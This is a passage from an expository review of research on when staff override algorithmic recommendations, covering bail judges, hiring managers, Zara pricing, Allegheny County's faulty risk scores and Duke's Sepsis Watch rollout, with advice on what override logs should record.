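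The trial may also have overstated how well managers normally perform. More than half the analysts received cases from the algorithm, so managers had fewer people to assign work to and could consider each one more carefully. Ferreira and Cermeño León did not test a system in which the algorithm drafts the lists and managers correct them.

### Changing the tool instead of the decision right

The Peruvian agency also tested a less intrusive form of support. In randomly selected cases, analysts saw suggested dates for finishing each stage, which they could ignore. These dates raised timely completion by about four percentage points, although the evidence is again borderline.

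The gain was about five points when managers assigned the cases and close to zero when the algorithm did. Ferreira and Cermeño León take this as a sign that automation works better supporting managers' discretion than replacing it. But the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, so the trial doesn't show that the dates would fail under automated assignment.

Analysts may also have finished cases with dates at the expense of cases without them. In the managers' group, analysts who had more cases with dates did finish a larger share of their work. But managers decided how many of these cases each analyst received, and may have given more to people who were already likely to finish on time.

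Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, changed its packing instructions rather than stop warehouse workers from departing from them. Its original algorithm told workers which items to pack in which box, and in what order, to minimise wasted space. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. According to slides by Imdahl, about three-quarters of the changes in box size were to a larger box, and packing took about 50% longer when workers departed from the instructions.

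Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons for these departures. Sometimes a worker knows something the algorithm doesn't and has a better solution. At other times the worker is unable or unwilling to carry out complicated instructions exactly. For example, items might fit into a small box only in an arrangement that is hard to achieve by hand. Ordering workers to comply would do little to fix this, because the instructions themselves are impractical.

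The researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and the new algorithm adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba then randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm. Among the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The new algorithm therefore prevented only about a fifth of the switches it targeted.

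This approach uses overrides to find the tool's faults. It suits a warehouse because managers can quickly measure whether the change saved time. Copying people's habits would be a mistake where the habits cause the problem. If Boston had trained its algorithm to predict which restaurants inspectors wanted to visit, the inspectors would probably have followed it more often and found fewer violations.

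### When discretion adds value

The trials suggest that discretion is most useful when people have relevant information that the software lacks. Colorado's staff knew what the caller had alleged, the retailer's buyers could hear about new parts from suppliers, and Peru's managers knew their analysts. Boston's inspectors also had local knowledge, but much of it probably duplicated the city's records. One manager interviewed for the restaurant study defended discretion by saying that inspectors know which restaurants tend to do poorly, but an average of past violations already shows this.

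*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports similar results from another retailer's records. Managers could improve forecasts by overriding a model when historical data were limited or conditions were uncertain, but overrides could do harm when managers were under pressure from stakeholders or had poorly aligned incentives. Private information therefore doesn't ensure that overrides help if managers also have a reason to misuse their discretion.

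Other differences between the trials could explain some of the results. Colorado's staff helped to design their tool, trained with examples of its limits and had to reach unanimous decisions in teams. Boston's inspectors worked from a list whose origins the city had only partly explained. The Colorado tool gave staff a score to consider alongside everything else, while the Boston list directed inspectors to specific places. These two trials alone can't show whether information, training, teamwork or the form of the advice made the difference.

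The researchers also measured success differently. In Boston, they counted violations, which the algorithms were designed to predict but which were only part of what inspectors cared about. In Colorado, they counted injuries recorded by hospitals, although the tool predicted foster-care placements. The Boston measure was therefore more favourable to the algorithms, and the inspectors may have seemed to fail partly because they were pursuing goals that nobody measured.

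The car-parts trial gives the clearest evidence that information matters, because the same firm used the same software for new and old products, and overrides helped with the new ones and hurt with the old. But new products may differ from old ones in other ways, and the trial covers a single company. A stronger test, which none of the five trials ran, would randomly vary both access to a tool and the right to override it, then compare cases where staff do and don't have additional information.

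Staff may also lose some of their advantage as software improves. The Colorado tool, which the county tested between 2020 and 2022, used a fairly simple statistical model and ignored the latest allegation. A current language model could read the call notes as well as the family's history. Staff would then have less information to add, and the county would need a new trial to find out whether their discretion still helped.

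## What override records show about judges, managers and caseworkers

Many organisations that never run a field trial still record when staff override a system's advice. Researchers can compare these decisions with later outcomes to estimate whether the overrides helped. But the decision itself often prevents researchers from observing the outcome that would show whether it was right. For example, if a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody can find out whether that person would have missed court.

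### The missing-outcome problem

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 80 of 100 defendants. The judge also releases 80, 70 of them from the algorithm's list and ten others. Eight of the 70 and four of the ten miss court or commit a new offence, for a total of 12.

The algorithm's total would include the same eight, plus anyone who would have misbehaved among the ten people on its list whom the judge jailed. That could be anywhere from none to all ten, so the algorithm's total is between 8 and 18. The court's records don't show whether the judge did better or worse than the algorithm.

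*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases involving 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, from October 2016 to March 2020. Because no one can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes the best or the worst about every jailed defendant.

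They narrowed this range by using differences between the judges. Judges worked shifts in rotation, so those on duty at similar times saw similar defendants. But some judges released little more than 70% of defendants, while others released over 95%. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate how many defendants would misbehave if the court released everyone. A judge who released everyone would reveal the answer. Without such a judge, researchers can plot each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who misbehaved, draw a line through the points, and extend it to a release rate of 100%. In this city the line reached 14.7%.
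2. Repeat the estimate for defendants at or below a given risk score. For example, the algorithm recommended releasing 84.5% of defendants, and the estimate for that group was 13.8%. Doing this for many scores gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at any release rate.
3. Compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, and adjust the results for chance.

The third step uses the same release rate for both because a strict judge could otherwise look skilled just by jailing more people.

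The extended line is the weak point because it estimates outcomes at release rates that few judges reach. Angelova and colleagues therefore also extended it only as far as the most lenient judge, then made best-case and worst-case assumptions about the algorithm's remaining defendants. Their main result hardly changed under either assumption.

### Ninety per cent of judges did worse

The algorithm was a points system based on age, criminal record and current charges. Judges jailed 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended jailing. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges had a higher misconduct rate among the defendants they released than the algorithm would have had at the same release rate, while 10% had a lower one. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

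The 90% figure reflects the net effect of all of a judge's overrides, so a judge in that group may still have made many good ones. The researchers also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random. This estimate is less certain, because its standard error is 14 percentage points, compared with six for the 90% figure.

Differences in skill between judges seem to persist. Among 54 judges with enough cases, if one judge's estimated misconduct rate was one percentage point higher than another's in the first half of their cases, it was about 0.7 points higher in the second half.

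Angelova and colleagues split the judges into two groups to find out what the better ones did differently. The weaker group consisted of judges with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm. Everyone else went into the stronger group, even a judge with an 80% probability of doing worse.

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and treated the information it used in much the same way. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree didn't predict which group a judge was in, though former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group. The main differences involved information that the algorithm lacked:

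- Weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people whose reports noted aggravating factors, which did predict it.
- Weaker judges were ten percentage points more likely to set money bail, often without information about what the defendant could afford. Stronger judges more often required supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems.
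- After a case in which an unrelated defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, weaker judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer people over their next four shifts. Stronger judges' release rates hardly changed.

In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones also said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less to race. Angelova and colleagues call the evidence on these mechanisms suggestive. The survey was small, and the judges who set money bail may differ in other ways.

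### Who should keep the right to override

A court would have to identify its best judges before it could let only them override the algorithm, a policy these results seem to support. The average judge in the data had about 610 cases and released about 500 defendants, roughly 16% of whom misbehaved. By a simple calculation, chance alone could move that judge's misconduct rate by about three percentage points in either direction, more than the average gap between judges and the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues likewise warn that estimates of individual judges' performance are generally too imprecise to be reliable.

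An organisation can learn more by pooling overrides across people and sorting them by reason. Sixty judges might together override the algorithm thousands of times because of a missing telephone number, enough to show that this reason rarely justifies an override. The court could then stop accepting it while still letting judges act on evidence of mental illness. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which facts to consider, giving them regular feedback, and adding the useful facts to the algorithm.

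Counting overrides wouldn't identify the weaker judges, since both groups made about the same number. Counting may work better in hiring. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2017), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that gave applicants for low-skilled service jobs an online test. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. We can't observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed in the job. Length of stay matters because half of all workers who left did so within 99 days, often after several weeks of paid training.

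The test contained useful information, as introducing it made new workers stay about a quarter longer. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant over someone with a higher rating. They divided this count by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made with the same applicants and vacancies. The average rate was 22%.

Among managers with similar applicants, those who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner. In the firms that measured output, these hires were no more productive. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something useful, those who did so more often should have made better hires. The results suggest that many overrides came from bias or mistakes, and that a firm might gain by limiting them.

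Part of this pattern could arise because the records contained hires but not job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test. If the firm was in a town with plenty of better jobs, its workers might also leave sooner, through no fault of the manager. Hoffman and colleagues adjusted for location and local unemployment, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

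### When an override serves another goal

A judge may also override a risk score for the sake of something the score doesn't measure. In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies on their risk of reoffending, to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores influenced judges. Offenders who scored just on the low-risk side of the cut-off received sentences about 23% shorter than those just on the other side. But fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative to prison received one, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

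Young offenders often had high scores, because age is one of the best predictors of crime. Judges were still systematically lenient with them, in keeping with a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by four percentage points relative to older defendants, but a simulation suggests that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the scores.

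In the 2024 version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that strict adherence to the algorithm would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for the young. If these overrides are judged only by reoffending, much of the judges' leniency toward young defendants counts as error. Whether their discretion did harm therefore depends partly on how much one values leniency for a 20-year-old.

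Stevenson and Doleac suspect that bail judges are also reluctant to jail the young. If they are right, earlier research may have exaggerated how badly judges predict misconduct. This reluctance could explain some of Angelova and colleagues' results, although the law in the city they studied required bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also analysed defendants separately by age, race, education and seriousness of charge, and in every group at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Leniency towards one of these groups is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

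People can also have hidden reasons for accepting recommendations. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges felt safer releasing someone when they could point to the recommendation if things went wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess's model similarly describes a judge who fears contradicting a tool. Albright also found that differences in how closely judges followed the recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

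### When the score itself is wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to test whether staff resist bad advice. Since August 2016 the county's child-protection hotline had shown its screeners a risk score from 1 to 20 for each family. Screeners decided which reports to investigate, but they needed a supervisor's approval to leave a report uninvestigated if it had one of the highest scores for the risk of a child's removal from home. The county later discovered that its software had retrieved some family history incorrectly, often as zeros, so some scores were too high or too low.

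*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners saw with those they should have seen. Screeners investigated 66% of the families whose scores triggered the approval rule, but only 57% of those whose scores triggered it by mistake. They were therefore more likely to override a mistaken score, even though overriding required a supervisor's approval.

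Screeners were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Of the families investigated, the county offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low and 15% of the others, which suggests that the screeners had found real problems.

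The results for the Allegheny screeners and the bail judges seem to conflict because the two groups faced different problems. The screeners could listen to the call and look up the family history that the software had failed to retrieve from the same database. Even without noticing that a score was wrong, they could weigh the rest of the file and reach a decision closer to the one a correct score would have supported. The bail judges were trying to improve on a score that was working as intended. An organisation could reasonably expect its staff to catch some faulty inputs without expecting them to predict better than a sound model.

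The study also measures success mainly by the corrected score, so it doesn't show that screeners did better than a working algorithm would have. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the screeners had all learned the job before the tool arrived. Staff who had always worked with the tool might be less practised at reading the file and more likely to accept a faulty score.

### Price recommendations at Zara

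Managers may not follow a tool even when they are paid for the result it maximises. The fashion retailer Zara built software to recommend prices for its end-of-season sales, and a 2008 pilot raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Each manager was responsible for prices in one country and was paid in proportion to revenue, and Zara assumed that managers would follow the software's advice without further pressure.

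Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, examined how managers responded to Zara's pricing software over seven sales seasons from 2010 to 2013. In the first season, managers followed 61% of recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46% in countries where franchises did. When managers did not follow a recommendation, they mostly set a lower price. The software often recommended leaving a price unchanged, because selling fewer items at a higher price can bring in more money than clearing the shelves.

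Managers had previously cut prices when stock seemed likely to outlast the sale, and they appear to have kept doing so. Each additional week a product was expected to take to sell out made them about one percentage point more likely to reject the recommended price. Zara's screen may have encouraged this habit because it still prominently displayed stock levels and sales speed.

In 2011, Zara's screen began showing managers the revenue they had earned as a share of what the initial stock would have brought in at full price. This had no significant effect on how often they followed the advice. In 2012, Zara added each manager's figure for the same week of the previous year. The share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the share among managers in countries with Zara-owned stores. A manager learns little from a figure of 60%,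 for example, but can see that it is worse than last year's 65%.

Zara changed every manager's screen at once, so Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca had to use the managers of Zara-owned stores as a comparison group. These managers had helped design the new screen and saw it too, so the comparison may understate the screen's effect. The comparison could also be misleading if the franchises were catching up with the Zara-owned stores for other reasons.

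The franchise managers who had followed the advice least increased their use of it the most, by 15 percentage points, while those who had followed it most began to follow it less. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because people with extreme figures in one season tend to have more ordinary ones in the next. Revenue improved over the same period, but the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from following the software.

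### What an override log should record

To measure whether operators' trust is calibrated, an organisation needs to log the operator's first view, the advice, the reason for the decision and the outcome.

| What to record | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's view before seeing the advice | Shows whether the advice changed anything | Zara's records don't show which accepted prices managers would have chosen anyway |
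| The advice exactly as the operator saw it | A later recalculation may give a different answer | Allegheny County's wrong scores could not be recreated afterwards, so the study depended on saved copies |
| The reason for the decision, and any steps that led to it | Separates private information from habit, other goals and necessity | The hiring records left out offers that applicants had declined |
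| The outcome, and whether the decision prevented anyone from observing it | Shows who was right, and where nobody can know | The bail records contain no outcomes for people who stayed in jail |

Organisations are most likely to leave the operator's initial view out of the log. In a hypothetical log of 500 cases, each with two possible answers, the operator initially disagrees with the system in 100. The system is right in 60 of these, and the operator switches to its answer in 45 of them. The operator is right in the other 40 but switches to the system's answer in ten.

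If the log includes the operator's first views, a manager can calculate that the operator rejected right advice on 15 of 60 occasions (25%) and gave up a right answer for wrong advice on ten of 40 (also 25%). Without them, the log shows 455 acceptances and 45 overrides, of which 30 were correct. The overrides look fairly good, but the manager can't distinguish the ten cases in which the operator abandoned a right answer from the other acceptances.

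Asking for a first view takes time and can change the decision, as it did for the veterinary radiologists who became less likely to agree with the AI. An organisation could ask in a random sample of cases, which would limit both effects and let it compare those cases with the rest.

Operators can pick a reason from a menu without thinking, as the doctors in Birmingham did. It is more useful to ask them what information they have that the system lacks. Someone can check an answer such as "the caller described a new injury", but not one such as "clinical judgement". The organisation can then see whether overrides that cite a particular kind of fact turn out well.

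Outcomes also need a benchmark. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* reports that managers at a retailer of vehicle parts overrode a stocking model about 48% of the time in one product category and made the right decision in 53% of all cases. Judging whether the overrides helped also requires an estimate of how often the model alone would have been right.

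An override log can't show what would have happened under the decision that wasn't taken. Assigning cases to staff at random makes this gap easier to deal with, because it allows the kind of comparison that Angelova and colleagues made between judges. Where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, an organisation can also ignore a random share of overrides and observe the results, as the car-parts retailer did. Courts can't use this second method, because it would mean jailing some people at random.

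The tools in these studies produced a score, a colour, a price or a simple recommendation, so researchers could tell whether someone had followed them. With a language model, an operator may keep half of a draft, rewrite the rest and ask for another version. A log with only "accepted" and "overridden" would miss most of this. It would need to include the operator's requests, each draft, the final text and the model version. Operators would also have to record their initial view before the first request, because the way they word a question can shape the advice they get.

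## Case studies of redesigned roles and workflows

An override log may not show whether a doctor ignored a tool because its advice was wrong or because opening it took too long. Researchers can often tell by watching people work and asking them about it. They may also notice work not captured by outcome measures, such as a nurse preparing for an awkward phone call, and find out whether the person doing it gets anything in return.

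### A tool that helped another department

*AI on the Front Lines*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes an AI tool that failed within three weeks of its launch at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina. Research had shown that patients with a particular type of heart attack didn't need intensive care. To prevent overcrowding, the leaders of the intensive care unit asked for a tool that would help emergency-room clinicians identify these patients and send them elsewhere. A team of cardiologists, data scientists and project managers spent a year building it.

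The emergency clinicians had to enter data into a system outside their normal workflow, but the intensive care unit got the benefit. The tool advised the clinicians on a question they felt able to answer themselves, and one emergency doctor said, "we don't need a tool to tell us how to do our job". Senior managers and intensive care staff could also see what the tool had recommended and whether the clinician had followed it.

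None of these complaints was about wrong advice, so a more accurate tool might have failed too. The clinicians were in a similar position to the operator in the economic models who does all the work of checking but bears only part of the loss from an error.

Performance measures can create the same mismatch. An online retailer built a tool to flag promising candidates among people who had applied for jobs on their own initiative. These applicants were more likely to accept an offer than people the recruiters had sought out. But the company judged recruiters partly on how many candidates they found with rare technical skills. Few applicants had those skills, so recruiters who used the tool would have looked less productive even though they were helping the company.

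The article's remedies are based on 15 decision-support tools that its authors observed at Duke over five years. The remedies are to give users a benefit of their own, spare them extra work, and leave alone the tasks they consider central to their job.

Duke's cardiologists wanted a tool to identify patients with low-risk blood clots in the lung, who could go home instead of staying in hospital. When the project team asked emergency clinicians what made these patients difficult, the clinicians said it was arranging care after discharge, so the team worked to make follow-up appointments easier to get. It also persuaded hospital leaders to start assessing emergency clinicians on how well they handled these patients.

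At Duke, the kidney specialists, who stood to gain most from a tool that predicts chronic kidney disease, helped to clean its data. Duke also created a clinical position to protect primary care doctors from more alerts. This clinician monitors over 50,000 adults, reviews the chart whenever the tool flags someone, and messages the patient's doctor only if the chart supports the warning. This reduces false alarms, but it also gives the clinician authority over the cases they dismiss, because the doctor never hears about them. A hospital that copied the arrangement would need to audit some of the dismissed alerts.

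Protecting people's core tasks can mean accepting a less valuable tool. At one fashion retailer, buyers rejected software that advised them on what to stock. The developers turned to a tool that helped store merchants decide when to mark down unsold clothes, which was expected to make less money but didn't intrude on the buyers' work.

Most of these remedies are meant to increase use of a tool rather than improve how people use it. The article also suggests letting users help design the test of a new tool, which does more for calibrated trust because it gives them evidence of where the tool works. The article gives no adoption rates or patient outcomes for any of the remedies, and Duke often combined several, so it is hard to tell which mattered.

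### From the model to the nurse to the doctor

Duke's sepsis tool, Sepsis Watch, required a new role as well as new software. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and doctors can treat it if they recognise it early. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, and Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, describe how an alert reached a doctor after the launch in November 2018:

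1. Every hour, the model estimated how likely each emergency patient was to develop sepsis within the next four hours. A separate program checked every five minutes for patients who already met the criteria.
2. A tablet app showed each patient as a coloured card. Black meant that the patient met the criteria, while red, orange and yellow meant high, medium and low risk.
3. A nurse from the rapid response team, which helps with deteriorating patients throughout the hospital, read the charts of patients with black or red cards and phoned the senior emergency doctor.
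4. The doctor decided whether to treat the patient for sepsis.
5. If the doctor agreed, the nurse tracked the tests and drugs due within three and six hours, and followed up on any that were missing.

On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria and another seven were at high risk. The team set the alert threshold partly to keep the number manageable for one nurse.

Duke gave the job to nurses because an earlier warning system had sent too many alarms to front-line staff without improving patients' outcomes. Emergency doctors told Sandhu and colleagues that they tended to ignore pop-up alerts, but a phone call got their attention at once. The nurses took pride in the new role. One preferred it to the physical work of the ward because it used their mind in a different way.

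The doctor kept the right to diagnose sepsis and order treatment. The nurse could do neither, but had some influence over those decisions by choosing when to call the doctor and how to describe the patient.

The nurse's follow-up may have mattered as much as the model's prediction. In the six months to August 2018, only 51% of the 1,377 patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department received antibiotics and two important tests within three hours. Clinical leaders had found that patients often got part of the recommended treatment but not the later steps. Emergency doctors also said they already thought about sepsis all the time.

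Duke planned to compare results before and after the launch, but that can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the nurse who phoned to ask why nobody had given the antibiotics. If more patients received the full treatment after the launch, either could be the cause. A hospital could test the model's contribution by giving the nurses its list on some days and a list from simple rules on others.

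### The work of making alerts acceptable

In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins (2020) use *repair work* to mean mending the relationships and routines that a new system disrupts. At Duke, the rapid response nurses did most of this work. Elish and Watkins argue that such work is often hidden and undervalued.

Before Sepsis Watch, these nurses had little contact with emergency doctors. With the tool, they had to phone a senior doctor, often a stranger, about a patient they had never seen. Hao's *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* quotes one nurse's reaction to the plan: "Are you kidding me?" The head nurses held pizza parties to win their colleagues over.

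The nurses also worked out ways to make the calls go better, such as discussing several patients in one call, not calling at the end of a shift, and asking whether it was a good time. Many mentioned a detail from the patient's chart to show they had read it. A record of alerts and treatments would include almost none of this effort.

Doctors sometimes asked why the tool had flagged a patient who didn't look ill. The model's output included no reasons, so the nurses often couldn't answer. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," said Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*.

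The developers of Sepsis Watch gave explanations low priority. In *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), they point out that doctors rely on laboratory tests without knowing exactly how they work. The comparison is reasonable, but doctors know from long experience and published error rates when to doubt a blood test, and they had no such experience with Sepsis Watch. Several asked for feedback on patients whose sepsis they had missed and the tool had caught, which would have helped them judge the tool without an explanation of the algorithm.

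The team also avoided the term "artificial intelligence" in all its communications and called Sepsis Watch a tool to support staff. This may have prevented some resistance, but there were still misunderstandings. One nurse said doctors wouldn't treat patients who looked stable because they didn't realise the tool was predicting a decline that hadn't started.

Professional standing limited what the nurses could achieve. One nurse said they didn't argue if a doctor wasn't worried about sepsis, because the doctor knew the patient and the nurse was only looking at a screen. Another thought that telling an unfamiliar doctor to start antibiotics "wouldn't go down too well". This deference kept relations friendly, but nurses would have needed to argue when a doctor wrongly dismissed a warning, which is when warnings are most valuable. Nurses thought such conversations would be easier in person.

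Sendak and colleagues estimate that the project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, or roughly four people working full time for a year, not counting students and trainees. In the last four weeks before the launch, the team spent nearly 12 hours a week building relationships between the groups. Another hospital could install the same software with much less staff time, but its nurses and doctors might not communicate well with each other.

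### Advice at the wrong moment

Emergency doctors complained that the calls interrupted them and often told them nothing new. One said that whenever they ordered blood cultures, they got a Sepsis Watch call an hour later. This is plausible because the model's inputs include tests and antibiotics that doctors order when they already suspect an infection. These inputs made its predictions more accurate, but they also mean that an alert can partly reflect the doctor's own suspicion. A doctor who took the call as independent confirmation would count the same evidence twice, as in Kong and colleagues' model.

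An accuracy test wouldn't reveal that a doctor had suspected sepsis before the model's alert. If the patient met the criteria for sepsis two hours after the alert, the test would still count the alert as a successful early warning.

Many nurses felt uncomfortable calling about a patient with little information in the chart, so they waited for more, which could delay a warning further. Suppose the model flags a patient at noon and the doctor would have recognised sepsis unaided at two o'clock. If the nurse waits for test results until half past one, only 30 minutes of the two-hour head start remain. If the doctor is then busy resuscitating someone, the warning may come too late to help. Calling at noon would avoid the delay, but the nurse would have less evidence to give the doctor and would probably raise more false alarms.

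The best time to call was therefore the short period after the doctor had examined the patient but before they had diagnosed sepsis or started treatment. Duke later stopped requiring calls about patients for whom the doctor had clearly ruled out sepsis or begun treating it. For reminders about unfinished treatment, the nurse at first called a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass the message on. Duke changed this to calling the patient's bedside nurse directly, which worked better.

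### Radiologists who found their own routines

Staff also need a way to compare the AI's answer with their own. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) studied three departments of a large US hospital where radiologists used AI tools to diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer or assess children's bone age. In all three, the tools' results often differed from the radiologist's first judgement and came without an explanation, which left the radiologist less certain than before.

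Radiologists in only one of the three departments regularly used the AI's results in their final judgements. They had developed what Lebovitz and colleagues call interrogation practices, ways of relating the AI's conclusion to their own knowledge. Radiologists in the other two departments didn't do this, and the AI's results didn't influence their final decisions.

This suggests that a department should give staff time and a method for questioning the AI. But the departments used different tools for different tasks. Radiologists may have made the effort to question one tool because its answers were more useful, in which case the same practices would help less elsewhere.

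A hospital in Brisbane, Australia, largely left its radiologists to work out such a method for themselves. For *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) conducted 43 interviews there about a commercial tool that marks possible abnormalities on chest scans. They held 16 before the launch, nine during the eight-week rollout and 18 afterwards. Four radiologists had tried the tool in 2021 and liked it.

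The rollout itself was poorly organised. Several radiologists remembered no real training, and a radiographer said that nobody had told most of the radiographers about it. The tool added many images to each scan and marked things that didn't matter, including, in one case, faeces in the bowel. Its results also didn't always appear, and their order varied from scanner to scanner. Radiologists dealt with this in different ways:

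| What individual radiologists did | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Wrote their report, then looked at the AI's results | The results rarely changed the report |
| Looked at the AI's marks, then went back to the ordinary scan | The marks could direct their attention, usefully or not |
| Held finished reports for hours in case more results arrived | Reports reached the patient's doctors later |
| Ignored the results | The hospital got no benefit from the tool |

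Naicker and colleagues describe this as individual adaptation instead of a coordinated redesign. The differences between radiologists' routines matter because the experiment with veterinary radiologists found that the order of steps can change how often people agree with an AI. In effect, the Brisbane radiologists were using several workflows at once, though no one had chosen this arrangement. A study of the tool's effect on accuracy there would average across these workflows, and a new radiologist could learn a different routine from each colleague.

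The interviewers counted 56 barriers before the launch, 55 during the rollout and 82 afterwards, but they held twice as many interviews after the rollout as during it. Per interview, the figures are about 3.5, 6.1 and 4.6, so complaints seem to have peaked during the rollout and then eased. The number of helpful factors per interview rose from 1.1 to 1.6 and then 1.8, partly because some radiologists found the tool useful as a second check. These comparisons are rough, since most people took part only once and the counts give minor irritations the same weight as serious faults.

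*Unravelling the Deep Tensions of Human-AI Collaboration*, an INSEAD Knowledge article, draws on a study of Danish hospitals. Clinicians there often made their own assessment before consulting the AI because they wanted to feel that the decision was still theirs. One radiology department took a more coordinated approach, introducing the AI as a second reader and encouraging staff to record where they disagreed with it and discuss the patterns together. These discussions could help staff learn which kinds of case the AI gets wrong, but the article doesn't report whether their accuracy improved.

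People may also adapt their other work to a tool, as clinicians at Penda Health in Kenya did when they changed their documentation habits.

### More work and unclear responsibility

Checking an AI's output takes time even when the check changes nothing. In *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, Modi (2026) argues that hospitals often add AI advice to existing tasks without removing any of those tasks. A clinician who already knows that a patient is at high risk may still have to check the data behind the score, acknowledge the alert and record whether they agree. Modi calls this *verification work*.

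Suppose a tool saves a clinician 25 minutes of other work per shift but raises 40 alerts that each take a minute to deal with. The clinician ends up with 15 more minutes of work. Making the alerts more accurate won't change this unless the clinician also gets fewer of them or has less to do for each. The same problem arises outside hospitals, such as when programmers can't review AI-written code as fast as it arrives.

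Modi recommends mapping the workflow before a launch and removing low-value tasks, stating who has the final say, and spending some of the savings on staff. The article bases this advice on other people's research, not a trial, and doesn't compare hospitals that redesigned their workflows with similar ones that didn't. The studies it cites link AI systems to heavier mental workload and burnout, but hospitals that adopt AI may differ in other ways, such as being short of staff. Extra work can also be welcome. Duke's nurses enjoyed theirs, although they had chosen neither the tool nor the task. Many had a say in the design, and the role gave them more interesting work.

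Each additional mark an AI tool makes can also add to radiologists' responsibility, because it gives them something else to check or be blamed for missing. A Brisbane consultant said radiologists feel obliged to comment on anything that appears on the screen and believe they are legally expected to review it all. Another consultant said that reporting every possible dot would make a report ten pages long. The radiologists couldn't easily get the tool changed, and they didn't know whether they or the vendor would be liable for its mistakes.

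When the calls began, some emergency doctors at Duke similarly feared that they could face a malpractice suit if they decided not to treat a patient after a warning and the patient then developed sepsis. The experiments with mock jurors suggest that this fear is reasonable. The fear could also lead doctors to give unnecessary antibiotics just to be safe. Duke planned to monitor overtreatment as part of its evaluation.

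Following an alert can be dangerous too. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) reports that an elderly woman with very low blood pressure was flagged for sepsis at a Nevada hospital. Staff told the nurse to act on the flag, but the woman was on dialysis, and the intravenous fluids often given for sepsis can harm people whose kidneys can't remove them. A clinician stepped in before the treatment began. If a hospital expects staff to follow every flag, a nurse may be responsible for the patient without having the authority to refuse to act on one.

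INSEAD Knowledge recommends matching responsibility to actual decision-making power. For example, a hospital could state when a nurse may stop a protocol and who must answer the nurse's objection. It could also hold the people who set an alert threshold responsible for the false alarms it produces.

### What striking cases can establish

Case studies may not be representative, because researchers and editors tend to choose dramatic failures or carefully organised successes over tools that half the staff use without much enthusiasm. The MIT Sloan Management Review article concentrates on tools that Duke successfully introduced. The people who built Sepsis Watch also wrote much of what is known about it, and four of the 15 doctors and nurses in the interview study had helped to develop it.

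Some claims about Sepsis Watch go further than the evidence. Hao wrote that it had dramatically reduced deaths, citing anecdotal evidence from Duke's managers and clinicians, but Sendak and colleagues presented no data on patients' outcomes. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a 2025 review, credited the tool with improving treatment and reported that 62% of patients received antibiotics within three hours, but that figure comes from before the launch. The accounts of the nurses' work may be accurate, but they don't show that patients did better.

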